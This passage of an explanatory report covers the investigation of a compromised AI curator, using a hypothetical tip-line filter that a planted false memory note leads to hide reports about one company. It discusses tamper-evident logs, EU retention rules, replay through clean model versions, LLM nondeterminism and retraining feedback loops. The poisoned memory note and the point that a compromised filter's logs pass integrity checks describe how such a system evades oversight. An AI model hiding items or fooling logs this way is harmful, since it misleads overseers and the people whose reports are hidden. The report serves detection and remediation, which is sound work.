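If the hashes match, nobody has altered the entries since the outside copy was made, but this doesn't show that the entries were true. The compromised filter really did give report 3,817 a score of 0.61, so a log of its behaviour would pass every check. Someone who controls the logging software could also record a false input or leave out a report before the entries are hashed.

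Omissions from the log are easier to catch than false entries. The agency can number reports on a separate machine as they arrive, before the filter sees them. If that machine counted 10,000 reports in a month and the log has 9,991, nine are missing. The agency can also give each sender a receipt with the hash of their report, and the sender can later ask the agency to match it to a log entry. The best check for a false score is to run the saved input through the saved version of the filter again.

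### Six months of logs

The EU's AI Act contains logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include tools that screen job applicants but generally not social media feeds. It is less clear whether the tip line counts as high-risk, because the Act lists some law-enforcement uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence, but does not specifically list sorting tips.

The European Commission's *Article 12* page says that high-risk systems must allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, but the article specifies minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Logs for that use must include the times of use, the reference database, the people who verified the results, and the input data "for which the search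 has led to a match". Inputs that produced no match aren't required, so if someone altered such a system to overlook one face, a log with only the required fields would hold no image of the person it missed.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both must keep logs longer if the system's purpose requires it, although data protection law can override the six-month minimum.

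None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments did not change the six-month minimum.

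Keeping logs for six months is too short for the tip line. If the investigator froze the log on the last day of month eight, it would cover only months three to eight. The 20,000 reports from the first two months would be gone, including about 18 of the 72 hidden ones. The filter was compromised in all six remaining months, so a break test would show a steady forwarding rate of 0.5% for the company and no sign that it had ever been higher. The agency would have needed to keep its logs for 11 months to have two clean months for comparison and allow a month to confirm the problem.

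Facebook's engineers noticed the surge from its software fault in October 2021. A six-month log saved then would have gone back only to April, long after the fault began. If Facebook had waited to save the log until it repaired the fault the following March, the records would have started in September, a few weeks before the surge.

Slow harms are common enough that *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats them as a separate category of risk. One of its examples is an agent that screens CVs, interviews candidates, hires some and then analyses their performance. A bias in such a system could become entrenched before anyone identified it, and the worst effects might appear only across many companies. Old records can also matter to the individuals concerned. When US hospitals corrected the transplant waiting times of kidney patients whom a race-based formula had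 delayed, missing laboratory records were an obstacle for some.

### Orders to preserve records

Authorities can sometimes stop an operator from deleting records it still has. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission supervises very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those that 10% of the EU's population visits each month. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list of these services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

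Romania held the first round of a presidential election on 24 November 2024. On 5 December, after Romania declassified intelligence pointing to Russian interference, the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve records. The Commission's *Commission, online platforms and civil society increase monitoring during Romanian elections* (2024) lists the records covered, which include internal documents and information on how TikTok's recommender systems are designed and function, and on how the company deals with coordinated manipulation. The announcement described no finding of wrongdoing. ANSA's *EU probes TikTok over Romania presidential elections* (2024) reported that the Commission opened formal proceedings later that month, in which it could demand the preserved material.

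The order may not cover the records a reconstruction needs. A design document explains how the recommender was meant to rank videos, but not which videos reached which voters. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the order more broadly as covering "all data and evidence linked to the Romanian elections", which might include exposure logs. The dates are also ambiguous. The press release says the order concerns elections held between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025, whereas Euronews (2024) reported that the order applied from 24 November. Taken literally, the Euronews version would leave out the campaign before the first round, when the feed could have influenced that vote.

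An order to preserve records can't bring back deleted ones, so it needs to come early. If a platform kept its exposure logs for 30 days, an order on 5 December would save everything since 5 November, but an order six months later would save nothing from the campaign. The investigation has taken longer than that. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* quotes a reply, written after the repeat election of May 2025, in which the Commission was still "collecting facts and data from all parties involved".

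On 17 January 2025, the European Commission ordered X to keep documents about planned changes to its recommender algorithms until the end of that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued additional investigatory measures regarding X's recommender system*. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA* reports that the Commission also requested documents on the existing system, including recent changes. Together, these documents would give investigators a history of changes that the company can't quietly alter, which would help them date a compromise.

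In January 2026 the European Commission extended its document retention order to X to cover all documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier summarized the message as "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them", according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *EU Commission Has Ordered X To Retain All Grok Documents*. Later that month the Commission widened its examination of X's recommender systems, part of an investigation open since December 2023 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

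The 2026 amendments to the AI Act give a similar power to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. It can order an operator to retain any data needed to check compliance with the Act. This power covers only certain systems, mainly those built into the largest platforms or made by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model. National authorities would usually oversee an employer's CV filter from a smaller supplier.

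### The case for keeping less

A complete tip-line log would contain the accusations of 80,000 people, many of whom could lose their jobs if their employers read them. An agency that deletes rejected reports after a month has much less to leak, and promising to do so may persuade a nervous witness to write. Chan and colleagues note that, for the same reason, companies running AI agents may choose not to store what users type. Some AI developers agree to store nothing by default for approved customers, and Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible.

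Data protection law also favours shorter retention, since organisations in the EU need a reason to keep personal data. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. An operator who wants to keep logs for two years has to justify the other eighteen months. A possible future investigation is a weak justification unless the operator can explain how long such faults take to discover.

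Storage cost matters less for a small system. At 50 kilobytes a report, the tip line would produce half a gigabyte a month, which fits on any laptop. A large feed might have a billion people opening it ten times a day, with 500 candidates each time and 100 bytes for each candidate. These invented figures give 500 terabytes a day, or 90,000 terabytes over six months.

Sampling solves that problem for the feed. Saving the full candidate pool for one visit in a thousand cuts the total to about 90 terabytes, and ten million visits a day are enough to measure how much a group's exposure changed. Sampling works badly for the tip line. If the agency kept a random 5% of its rejected reports, it would probably have 3 or 4 of the 72 hidden ones, with a 97.5% chance of having at least one. That might be enough to discover that reports were being hidden, but the agency would have lost the other 68 or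 so and could do nothing for the people who sent them.

An agency that keeps only a hash of a report can't read the report or give it to a clean filter until someone, such as a whistleblower, produces a copy. The agency can then hash the copy to confirm that it received exactly that document. Hashing does little to hide short, predictable data, because anyone can hash every name in a phone book and look for matches, so the agency should use a keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key.

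Sealed storage keeps everything but makes it difficult to open. The agency encrypts each report and splits the key between itself, a court and a privacy regulator, so that two of the three must agree before anyone can read it. Sealed storage also works with a tamper-evident log, which must never change. If the log's chain contains hashes of the encrypted reports, the agency can erase a report by destroying its key without breaking the chain.

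Sealing the log won't reassure a witness who fears that a court will order it opened. But for most people who send reports to the tip line, sealing seems better than deletion, because they wanted someone to read their report and deletion would make the filter's mistake permanent.

### Evidence outside the operator

If the operator kept too few records, whistleblowers may be able to fill some of the gaps, because they often keep copies of what they sent. Suppose the agency makes a public appeal and recovers 30% of the reports about the company. If people who keep copies are no different from the rest, it should get back about 22 of the 72 hidden reports. Each copy shows what the person wrote and perhaps when they sent it, but not how the filter scored it. People careful enough to keep copies may also write better reports, in which case any estimate from the copies would overstate what the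 filter hid.

Many platforms let users download a history of what they watched or liked, and researchers can combine the histories donated by several thousand volunteers. These files are unusually valuable because they show what people saw before anyone suspected a problem. However, they rarely include the posts the feed didn't show, and volunteers aren't a random sample of users.

EU law also entitles people to ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, and the organisation normally has a month to answer. A rejected job applicant might obtain the score a screening tool gave them. But the organisation can only provide data it still has, and applicants who don't know a filter rejected them have little reason to ask.

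Public sources help most with posts that were once visible. *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* (Rogers, 2025) describes ways to study moderation without the platform's help. Researchers can revisit old lists of web addresses and read the notices left where posts used to be, since the wording may show whether the platform or the user removed the post. They can compare archived copies of a platform's policy pages to see when a rule changed. They can also save posts and their rankings at regular intervals, in case the platform later removes or demotes them.

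The last method is the most useful for finding hidden items, because a demotion leaves no notice. But someone has to start using it before the compromise and guess which posts to follow. The EU's database of moderation decisions can't replace it, because researchers in Rogers's volume found that the database amounts to counts by category, with no references to the posts involved. They were also unable to use the DSA's new data-access provisions, and relied instead on web scraping, marketing tools and test accounts.

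Test accounts, which Rogers calls research personas, are profiles that researchers build up with chosen interests to see what a system recommends. In the European Parliament's *Inquiry on DSA enforcement*, a member cites a test by the campaign group Global Witness ahead of Romanian elections, which found that TikTok's feed disproportionately showed far-right content to users with balanced interests during the test.

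An account opened after someone discovers a compromise can't collect the earlier feed. By then, the operator may have repaired the ranking, and even an unrepaired feed draws on a different pool of posts. The account also lacks the history that shaped each real user's feed at the time. If the fault is still present, researchers can measure its effect now and assume that it was equally strong six months ago, but Facebook's intermittent surge shows that this assumption can be unsafe. By contrast, if X turned out to have had a fault while Morosini and colleagues were running their 1,120 accounts there, the researchers would already have a record of what the feed showed.

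## Re-running past inputs through a clean system

Replay means running recorded inputs through a clean version of a curator to see what it would have selected. The agency can do this if it kept its reports and the old versions of its filter. The earlier estimate of 72 hidden reports assumed that reports about the company deserved forwarding as often as any others, and replay can test that assumption.

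### The procedure

A replay has six steps:

1. Restore every input as it stood when the filter made its selection, including the full candidate pool and any notes or documents the filter read.
2. Choose a clean version, usually the last one before the compromise.
3. Run the compromised version on the restored inputs and check that it reproduces the logged outputs.
4. Run the clean version on the same inputs and machines, with the same limit on how many items it can forward.
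5. Compare the two selections item by item.
6. Report the result with its uncertainty, including any mismatches with the log, any missing inputs, and how much the answer depends on which clean version the investigator chose.

Step 3 tests whether the restoration worked, so it is needed even though the log already shows what the compromised filter did. Suppose the log shows a score of 0.61 for report 3,817, but the compromised version now gives it 0.70. Something in the restored set-up must differ from the original, perhaps a missing case summary or a new translation program. The clean version would run in the same faulty set-up, and the investigator couldn't detect the problem from its results alone.

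If the investigator can't find the cause, comparing the clean replay with a replay of the compromised version is safer than comparing it with the log. A flaw in the restoration then affects both replays, so much of its effect should cancel out.

### Replaying the tip line

Suppose the agency restores all 80,000 reports and runs the last clean version of the filter on them, with the usual limit of 500 a month. The table compares the reports this version selects with those the compromised filter forwarded.

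| Reports | Both forwarded | Only clean version forwarded | Only compromised version forwarded | Neither forwarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the company | 8 | 112 | 0 | 1,480 |
| About anyone else | 3,880 | 0 | 112 | 74,408 |

The clean version forwards 120 reports about the company, and the compromised filter forwarded 8 of those, so it hid 112. The amplification ratio is 8 ÷ 120, or about 0.07. The earlier estimate was 40 reports too low because it used the overall forwarding rate of 5%, while a clean filter forwards 7.5% of reports about this company. A higher rate is plausible if the company is breaking the law, since its employees may have documents to send. Estimates based on average rates could therefore be least accurate in the cases that matter most.

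Because of the monthly limit, 112 reports about other companies replaced the hidden ones, an average of 14 a month. If the compromise changed only the scores of reports about the company, the replacements were the lowest-ranked reports about other companies that the filter forwarded each month.

Replaying only the company's 1,600 reports and counting those that score above the logged cut-off of 0.74 would save time but give too high a number. There are only 500 places, so restoring the company's reports would raise the cut-off, perhaps to 0.75, and a report that scores 0.745 would still be excluded. If the filter scores each report independently, the investigator can rescore the 1,600, combine them with the logged scores of the rest and rank the whole month again. This shortcut assumes that the compromise did not affect any other scores. A full replay would also detect a penalty on a supplier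 with a similar name.

The check in step 3 shows how far to trust the 112. Suppose the compromised version reproduces 3,960 of the 4,000 logged selections and replaces the other 40 with different reports. Those 40 changes are noise. The company accounts for 2% of reports, so about one of the 40 should concern it, far too few to explain the 112. If the replay had missed 1,000 selections, the investigator would need to find out why before drawing any conclusion.

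A replay also assumes that the same 80,000 reports would have arrived whatever the filter did, which may be wrong if the filter's selections influenced what people sent later.

### Four million job applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) rescored real people on a large scale. The study concerns bias that models learned from data, not an attack on the system. It covers 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by models from one company, pymetrics.

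Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the study treats a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. The average position drew 2,404 applications, of which the model recommended 58.2%. Employers probably rejected most of the others without anyone looking at them.

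US regulators check for discrimination in hiring with the four-fifths test, which uses the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.90. A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the gap is also statistically significant, so the pooled result passes. HR Dive reported that pymetrics had previously published audits that pooled results in this way and showed no measurable bias.

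But the test is meant for individual jobs. Bommasani and colleagues repeated it for each position where enough applicants had stated their race. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of positions (82 out of 772), which had received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. They found adverse impact on Asian applicants in 5.32% of positions, which had received about 15% of all applications from Asian applicants. These counts are corrected for the false positives that come from running hundreds of tests. Without the correction, the share of positions for Black applicants would be 17.6%.

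Totals can hide such gaps because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each job, and the tool recommends these numbers:

| Job | Black applicants | White applicants | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
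|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Finance | 30 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |

The pooled figures look perfectly equal, although the finance job fails the test badly and the warehouse job fails it for white applicants. The overall rate is misleading for the tip line too, because its filter forwarded 5% of all reports throughout the compromise.

To measure how much difference the gaps made, the researchers calculated a shortfall, the number of extra recommendations a group would have received at the rate of the most selected group:

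shortfall = Σ *n* × (highest group's rate − this group's rate)

Here *n* is the number of applications from the group, and the sum covers every position with adverse impact on that group. For the invented finance job, the shortfall is 100 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 20. In the real data, the shortfall was 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants. The shortfall for Black applicants is spread over 39,986 applications, an average gap of about 29 percentage points.

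A shortfall is a weaker result than a replay because it can't show which 20 people should have got through. It also uses equal selection rates as the baseline, and the researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the analysis, so the researchers expect their figures to understate the problem.

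### Outcomes for applications nobody made

A pymetrics model gives the same score whenever it receives the same game data. Bommasani and colleagues used this to find out what would have happened if people had applied for other jobs. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 models. The company had changed its infrastructure over the years, and only 939 of the applicants could be scored. This gave about 465,000 outcomes for people who had originally been scored by an average of 1.23 models each.

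All 939 would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated applicants who chose only from models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually faced. In that simulation, people needed to apply to 25 models to bring their chance of total rejection below 0.1%. If the models had decided independently, 10 would have been enough. In the real data, 10% of people who applied for four positions got no recommendation.

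An investigator could use the same method after a compromise, with two added checks. The first is whether the rescoring reproduces the original scores, and the roughly 1,150 real scores already on file for the 939 applicants are enough to test this. The investigator should also check whether the 61 missing applicants differ from the rest. If most of them had applied in the earliest years, for example, the replay would provide little evidence about those years.

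These figures don't measure lost jobs. The researchers did not know how hiring managers used the recommendations, and a recommended applicant might still not get an interview. Rerunning the same models also reproduces any bias they learned, so it can't show whom an unbiased model would have chosen.

### Why language models give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each one at random according to probabilities it calculates. If the operator sets the temperature to zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same input produces the same output.

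Many newer models don't let operators control the temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that the October 2026 version of its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, rejects any request that sets a temperature. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). Logs can also be misleading. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) found that logs of one set of tests recorded a temperature of zero when the software had sent the model no temperature. Operators should therefore log the request actually sent as well as the settings they intended.

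Even at temperature zero, small rounding errors can change the output. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

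In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He explained why the order changes. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the post's conclusion that nearly all such services give inconsistent answers mainly because load, and therefore batch size, varies. The tip-line filter could therefore score the same report differently depending on how busy the server was.

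*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows in a small test at temperature zero that batching can change a model's output. The same prompt, run alone and in four kinds of batch, gave identical text except in a batch of eight, where the output changed at the 58th token. One prompt isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but a larger batch isn't necessarily worse, since batches of 32 and 128 gave the same text as the prompt run alone.

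Hardware can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12, although the questions and the model stayed the same. In one example, the probabilities for the next word were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" on one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another, which put "have" first. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because they write long texts, and one early difference can change everything after it.

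### Ways to make the outputs repeatable

Yuan and colleagues removed most of the variation by calculating in 32-bit precision instead of the usual 16-bit. The 9-point deviation fell to zero, and the deviation was at most 0.37 points on the other tests they report in most detail. Their software still stores the model in 16-bit form to save memory.

Thinking Machines instead rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affects their order. In a test summarised in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, this reduced 80 different outputs to one but made the model somewhat slower. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) examines a third approach, further training to make near-ties less common. Because this produces a different model, it can help only with future curators.

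The two numerical fixes also work best when an operator adopts them in advance. They make new runs agree with one another, but they can't recreate the rounding errors from when the filter scored report 3,817 on a server it shared with an unknown number of other requests. Replaying past inputs exactly is easier for an operator that runs its own model. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, observed exact replays from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

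### How often the decision changes

Different wording doesn't matter to a whistleblower if the filter still forwards the report. The more useful measurements therefore count changed decisions.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict for that question. The median was lower, at 4% for one model and 6% for the other, because most questions got stable verdicts and a few got nearly random ones. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the disagreement but didn't remove it. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so the test cases are more like reports near the cut-off than like the tip line as a whole.

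Khatchadourian tested triage directly, with up to 50 invented financial alerts that an AI agent could escalate, dismiss or investigate further. Across six models that used tools, the share of alerts that got the same decision in every run ranged from 68% to 100%. The model that scored 100% was a small one running locally. Full agreement is less likely with more runs. If a model makes its usual choice 90% of the time, three runs will all agree in 73% of cases, but eight will all agree in only 43%. The hosted models had an easier test because they had three runs per alert, while the local ones had eight.

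### Tools and web pages that have changed

If a filter searches the web or consults a company register, a replay may send it to pages that have changed or disappeared. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent uses its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which it receives frozen responses saved from the original run. A live rerun mixes the effect of the compromise with the effects of everything else that has changed since. Frozen responses avoid this, but the clean version may request a page that the compromised version never opened, so there will be no saved response. The investigator needs to decide before starting how to handle these requests, for example by looking for an archived copy from the right date and marking the report as uncertain if there isn't one.

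Recording software for AI agents can replay a saved run exactly only if it reuses the model's saved answers instead of calling the model again. *Chronicle* (2026) reproduced six recorded failures identically 20 times each without any model calls. Such replays are useful for examining what the compromised filter did, but they provide no evidence of what a clean filter would have done, because the saved answers came from the compromised one.

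Chronicle's main method, cut-point replay, is closer to what the agency needs. It runs new code at chosen steps and takes everything else from the record. If the cause was the false note in the tip-line filter's memory, the investigator could delete the note and rerun the scoring step on the saved case summaries. The investigator should also rerun the memory search, because a clean filter might have retrieved a different note in its place.

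### Retired models

A filter built on a rented model may be impossible to replay once the supplier withdraws the model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to the model fail after retirement. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it withdrew the model on 30 November. An agency that discovered a compromise in early October would have had about eight weeks to restore its inputs and finish every run. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so a model may remain available there for longer.

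OpenAI also stops accepting requests to a model through its standard API after the model's shutdown date. *Clarification needed*, a thread on its developer forum, lists that date as 11 December 2026 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Judging by the dates in their names, Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 each lasted 13 or 14 months. A fault that went unrepaired for more than two years, as Facebook's did, would have outlasted all three.

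Retiring a model doesn't always destroy the evidence. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights and hopes to make old models available again. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that retiring models limits research. A court or regulator might persuade a supplier to run a replay on preserved weights, but a small agency probably couldn't. It would do better to run the replay as soon as it suspects a compromise and save the outputs, even if it doesn't yet know which reports matter. An agency that uses an open-weight model can avoid depending on the supplier by keeping its own copy.

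A replay on the supplier's recommended replacement model can't isolate the effect of the compromise, because it would also measure the differences between the two models. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, treats even rerunning a prompt on the same hosted model a month later as "a new experiment".

### Comparing rates across many runs

A language model may respond differently to the same input each time, so the investigator should run the clean and compromised versions many times and compare how often each forwards a report. Suppose the clean version forwards report 3,817 in 14 of 20 runs (70%) and the compromised version does so in 1 of 20 (5%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 48% to 85% and 1% to 24%, but they don't overlap. If both versions really forwarded the report equally often, a gap this large in this direction would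 occur about once in 50,000 such comparisons.

The report was therefore probably hidden, but a clean filter would also have left it out about 30% of the time. For the company as a whole, the investigator can add up the differences:

expected number hidden = Σ (clean rate − compromised rate)

Report 3,817 contributes 0.65 to the total. If the clean version forwards the company's reports 7.5% of the time on average and the compromised version forwards them 0.5% of the time, the total is 1,600 × 0.07 = 112, the same as in the simpler replay. This total is more reliable than any list of individual reports because random errors tend to cancel out.

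Yagubyan found that a majority verdict needed 11 runs on average, and 15 for the least stable questions, to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50 runs. Running both versions 20 times on all 80,000 reports would produce 3.2 million scores. The agency could reduce this by running each version three times and continuing only with reports that score near the cut-off, since one that scores 0.2 three times is very unlikely to reach 0.74. It should still rank all the month's reports in each run, using saved scores for those it has stopped testing.

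If a filter works in several steps, such as summarising a report and then scoring the summary, repeated runs can also show where the report was lost. Shah's method keeps the earlier steps as recorded and reruns the filter from one step onward many times. Rerunning from an early step also regenerates all the later ones, which can make a step look responsible when a later one caused the loss. Shah therefore attributes the loss to the latest step from which rerunning still clearly changes the outcome. The method found the right step in simulations where Shah had planted the cause, though these were far simpler than a real filter.

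### If no version is clean

A replay needs a clean version of the filter, and there may not be one. The filter may have been biased from the start, for example if the agency trained it on the decisions of an investigator who always dismissed complaints about the company. All the pymetrics models learned from employers' existing staff, so going back to an earlier model would not necessarily have removed the bias.

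The tip-line investigator can avoid this problem by applying the name-swap test to the real reports. If the compromised filter forwards about 120 of the 1,600 when they name a similar firm instead, the name probably caused the loss. The test would understate the penalty if the filter could still recognise the company from other details in the report, such as a product or the chief executive's name. The same method could not remove race from the pymetrics data, because the games recorded behaviour and contained no racial label to replace.

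Another option is to use several unrelated models as baselines and report the range of results. The range may be wide, since the two models in Yagubyan's study agreed on only 76% of verdicts. Agreement between them wouldn't prove much, because models from one company may share the same bias. If the models disagree about a report, a person should read it.

### If the inputs have changed since the decision

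The agency may have updated its case summaries or replaced a translation since the filter read them. Suppose a witness's report accused a manager of bribery in month five, and prosecutors charged that manager in month seven. If the investigator replays the report in month nine with the current case summary, the accusation will look much stronger than it did in month five. The clean filter will forward the report, and the investigator will count it as one the compromised filter hid, even though a clean filter might also have rejected it in month five.

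Running both versions on the same updated summary doesn't fully solve this. The new information could lift the report over the cut-off in the clean version, while the penalty keeps it below the cut-off in the compromised one. It would then look as if the compromise had changed the original decision. A newer model can introduce the same hindsight even if the inputs are unchanged, because its training data may include news coverage of the charges.

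The best protection is a saved copy of everything the filter read, as it stood at the time. If only some inputs have changed, the investigator can run the replay with and without the affected reports and check whether the total changes much. If the old data no longer exists, a replay may be impossible. After a scoring fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, nobody could regenerate the wrong scores for an earlier period.

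An updated replay still helps investigators decide what to read now. If the current case summary makes an old accusation look credible, an investigator should open the report even if a clean filter would have rejected it in month five.

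## When the distortion fed back into the system

The replay that found 112 hidden reports ran one clean version of the filter on all eight months, using the 80,000 reports that people actually sent. But many filters retrain on the results of their own selections, so an item hidden in one month affects the rankings in the next. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) calls this the human-AI feedback loop, in which people's choices supply the training data and the trained system then influences their next choices.

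A post that nobody saw gets no clicks, and a report that nobody read leads to no findings. A user whose posts get no response may also post less, and a witness who hears nothing back may tell colleagues not to bother writing. Any reports they didn't write aren't in an archive, so no replay can include them.

### How the tip-line filter learns from silence

Suppose the cause was note 88, the false note in the filter's memory, and the agency deletes it at the end of month eight. The agency also retrains the filter every month on the previous 12 months of reports. Reports that investigators confirmed count as good examples, and all others, including those nobody read, count as bad ones. Investigators confirm 40% of the reports they receive about each company.

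A clean filter forwards 15 of the 200 monthly reports about the company, and investigators confirm 6 of them, or 3% of the 200. With the note in place, the filter forwards one a month, and the confirmed share falls to 0.2%. Across all reports, the average confirmed share is 2%. From the compromised months, the filter therefore learns that a report about this company is a tenth as likely as an average one to be worth reading, when it is 1.5 times as likely.

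To see what happens next, assume that the filter forwards the company's reports at 2.5 times the confirmation rate in its training data. With clean data, this gives the correct 7.5%. Since investigators confirm 40% of what they receive, and 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, the rule simplifies to

reports forwarded next month = average number forwarded over the previous 12 months

The filter is now copying its own past selections. Its training data for month nine covers four clean months and eight compromised ones, so it forwards (4 × 15 + 8 × 1) ÷ 12 = 5.7 of the company's reports.

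| Month | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports forwarded | 5.7 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The number keeps falling after the agency deletes the note, because the clean months drop out of the training data one by one. It eventually settles at less than a fifth of the correct figure. A real filter would also use each report's content, so a well-documented report might still get through and start a recovery. But an investigator who checked only the filter's memory would find nothing wrong there.

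The agency mistakenly treated unread reports as unfounded. If it trained the filter only on reports that someone had read, the company's record would be about 3 confirmed out of 8, close to the usual 40%. Eight reports are not much evidence, and they may have been unusually strong ones, but unread reports would no longer lower the company's confirmation rate.

### Why the loop doesn't correct itself

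*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a similar loop in software that decides where police should patrol. The loop can arise without an attacker because the software learns from the crimes discovered by the patrols it directs.

In the simplest model, one officer covers two areas. An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, and the officer draws one each day to decide where to go. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. When the chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually goes almost only to B. When the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of visits is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so it doesn't reliably reflect the equal rates.

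A confirmed report resembles a crime discovered on patrol, since it exists only if someone looked. Crimes that residents report themselves don't depend on where the officer goes. They weaken the loop but don't remove it. In the model, area A's long-run share of patrols is

*x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ]

where λ is A's true share of crime. κ is the total weight of residents' reports divided by the weighted difference between what patrols discover in the two areas. At rates of 10% and 11%, A has 48% of the crime. If residents' reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight, the formula gives A 46% of patrols, which is nearly right. If residents' reports carry only 10% of the weight, A gets 38%, and if they carry 1%, it gets 9%.

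The tip-line agency could add independent evidence by having investigators read a random sample of low-ranked reports every month. Ensign and colleagues also show that adjusting the data fed into a predictive policing system can prevent the runaway feedback loop without changing the system's algorithm.

### Undoing an attack by re-running only what it touched

Computer security has a similar problem. After a break-in, people go on working for days or weeks with files the intruder has altered. Restoring the last clean backup removes the intruder's changes, but it also removes everyone else's work since then.

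Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, built Retro, a system that undoes an attack on one Linux computer while keeping legitimate work. During normal use, Retro takes snapshots of the files and logs what each program reads and changes. This produces a graph of which actions depended on which. Once an administrator has identified the attacker's first action, Retro repairs the computer as follows:

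1. Restore the files that the action changed and remove the action from the history.
2. Find later actions that used those files.
3. Compare each action's input before and after the repair, and skip the action if its input is effectively the same.
4. Otherwise, restore whatever the action changed, run it again with the corrected input, and check the actions that depended on it.

Step 3 prevents most unnecessary work. If an intruder adds an account to the password file, every later login reads the altered file. But an existing user's login depends only on that user's entry, so Retro doesn't need to repeat it. In one real attack, in which the intruder changed the administrator's password, this check reduced the number of processes (running programs) that needed repair from 430 to one.

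The researchers tested Retro on ten attacks: two captured on a decoy computer, two they designed to be difficult, and six from an earlier study. Retro repaired the damage from all ten, six of them without help. In two others, an administrator had to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and in the last two, people had to redo some work by hand. Retro slowed the computer by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day, depending on the workload.

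In one of the difficult cases, the attacker replaced the program that handles remote logins. Every remote session had passed through it, so the check in step 3 saved no work and Retro had to repair 530 processes. Retro also prompted the administrator to redo the sessions by hand, which Kim and colleagues admit would be impractical on a real system. A compromised curator is more like this login program than like an altered password file, because every item passes through it.

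### Applying a fix to the past

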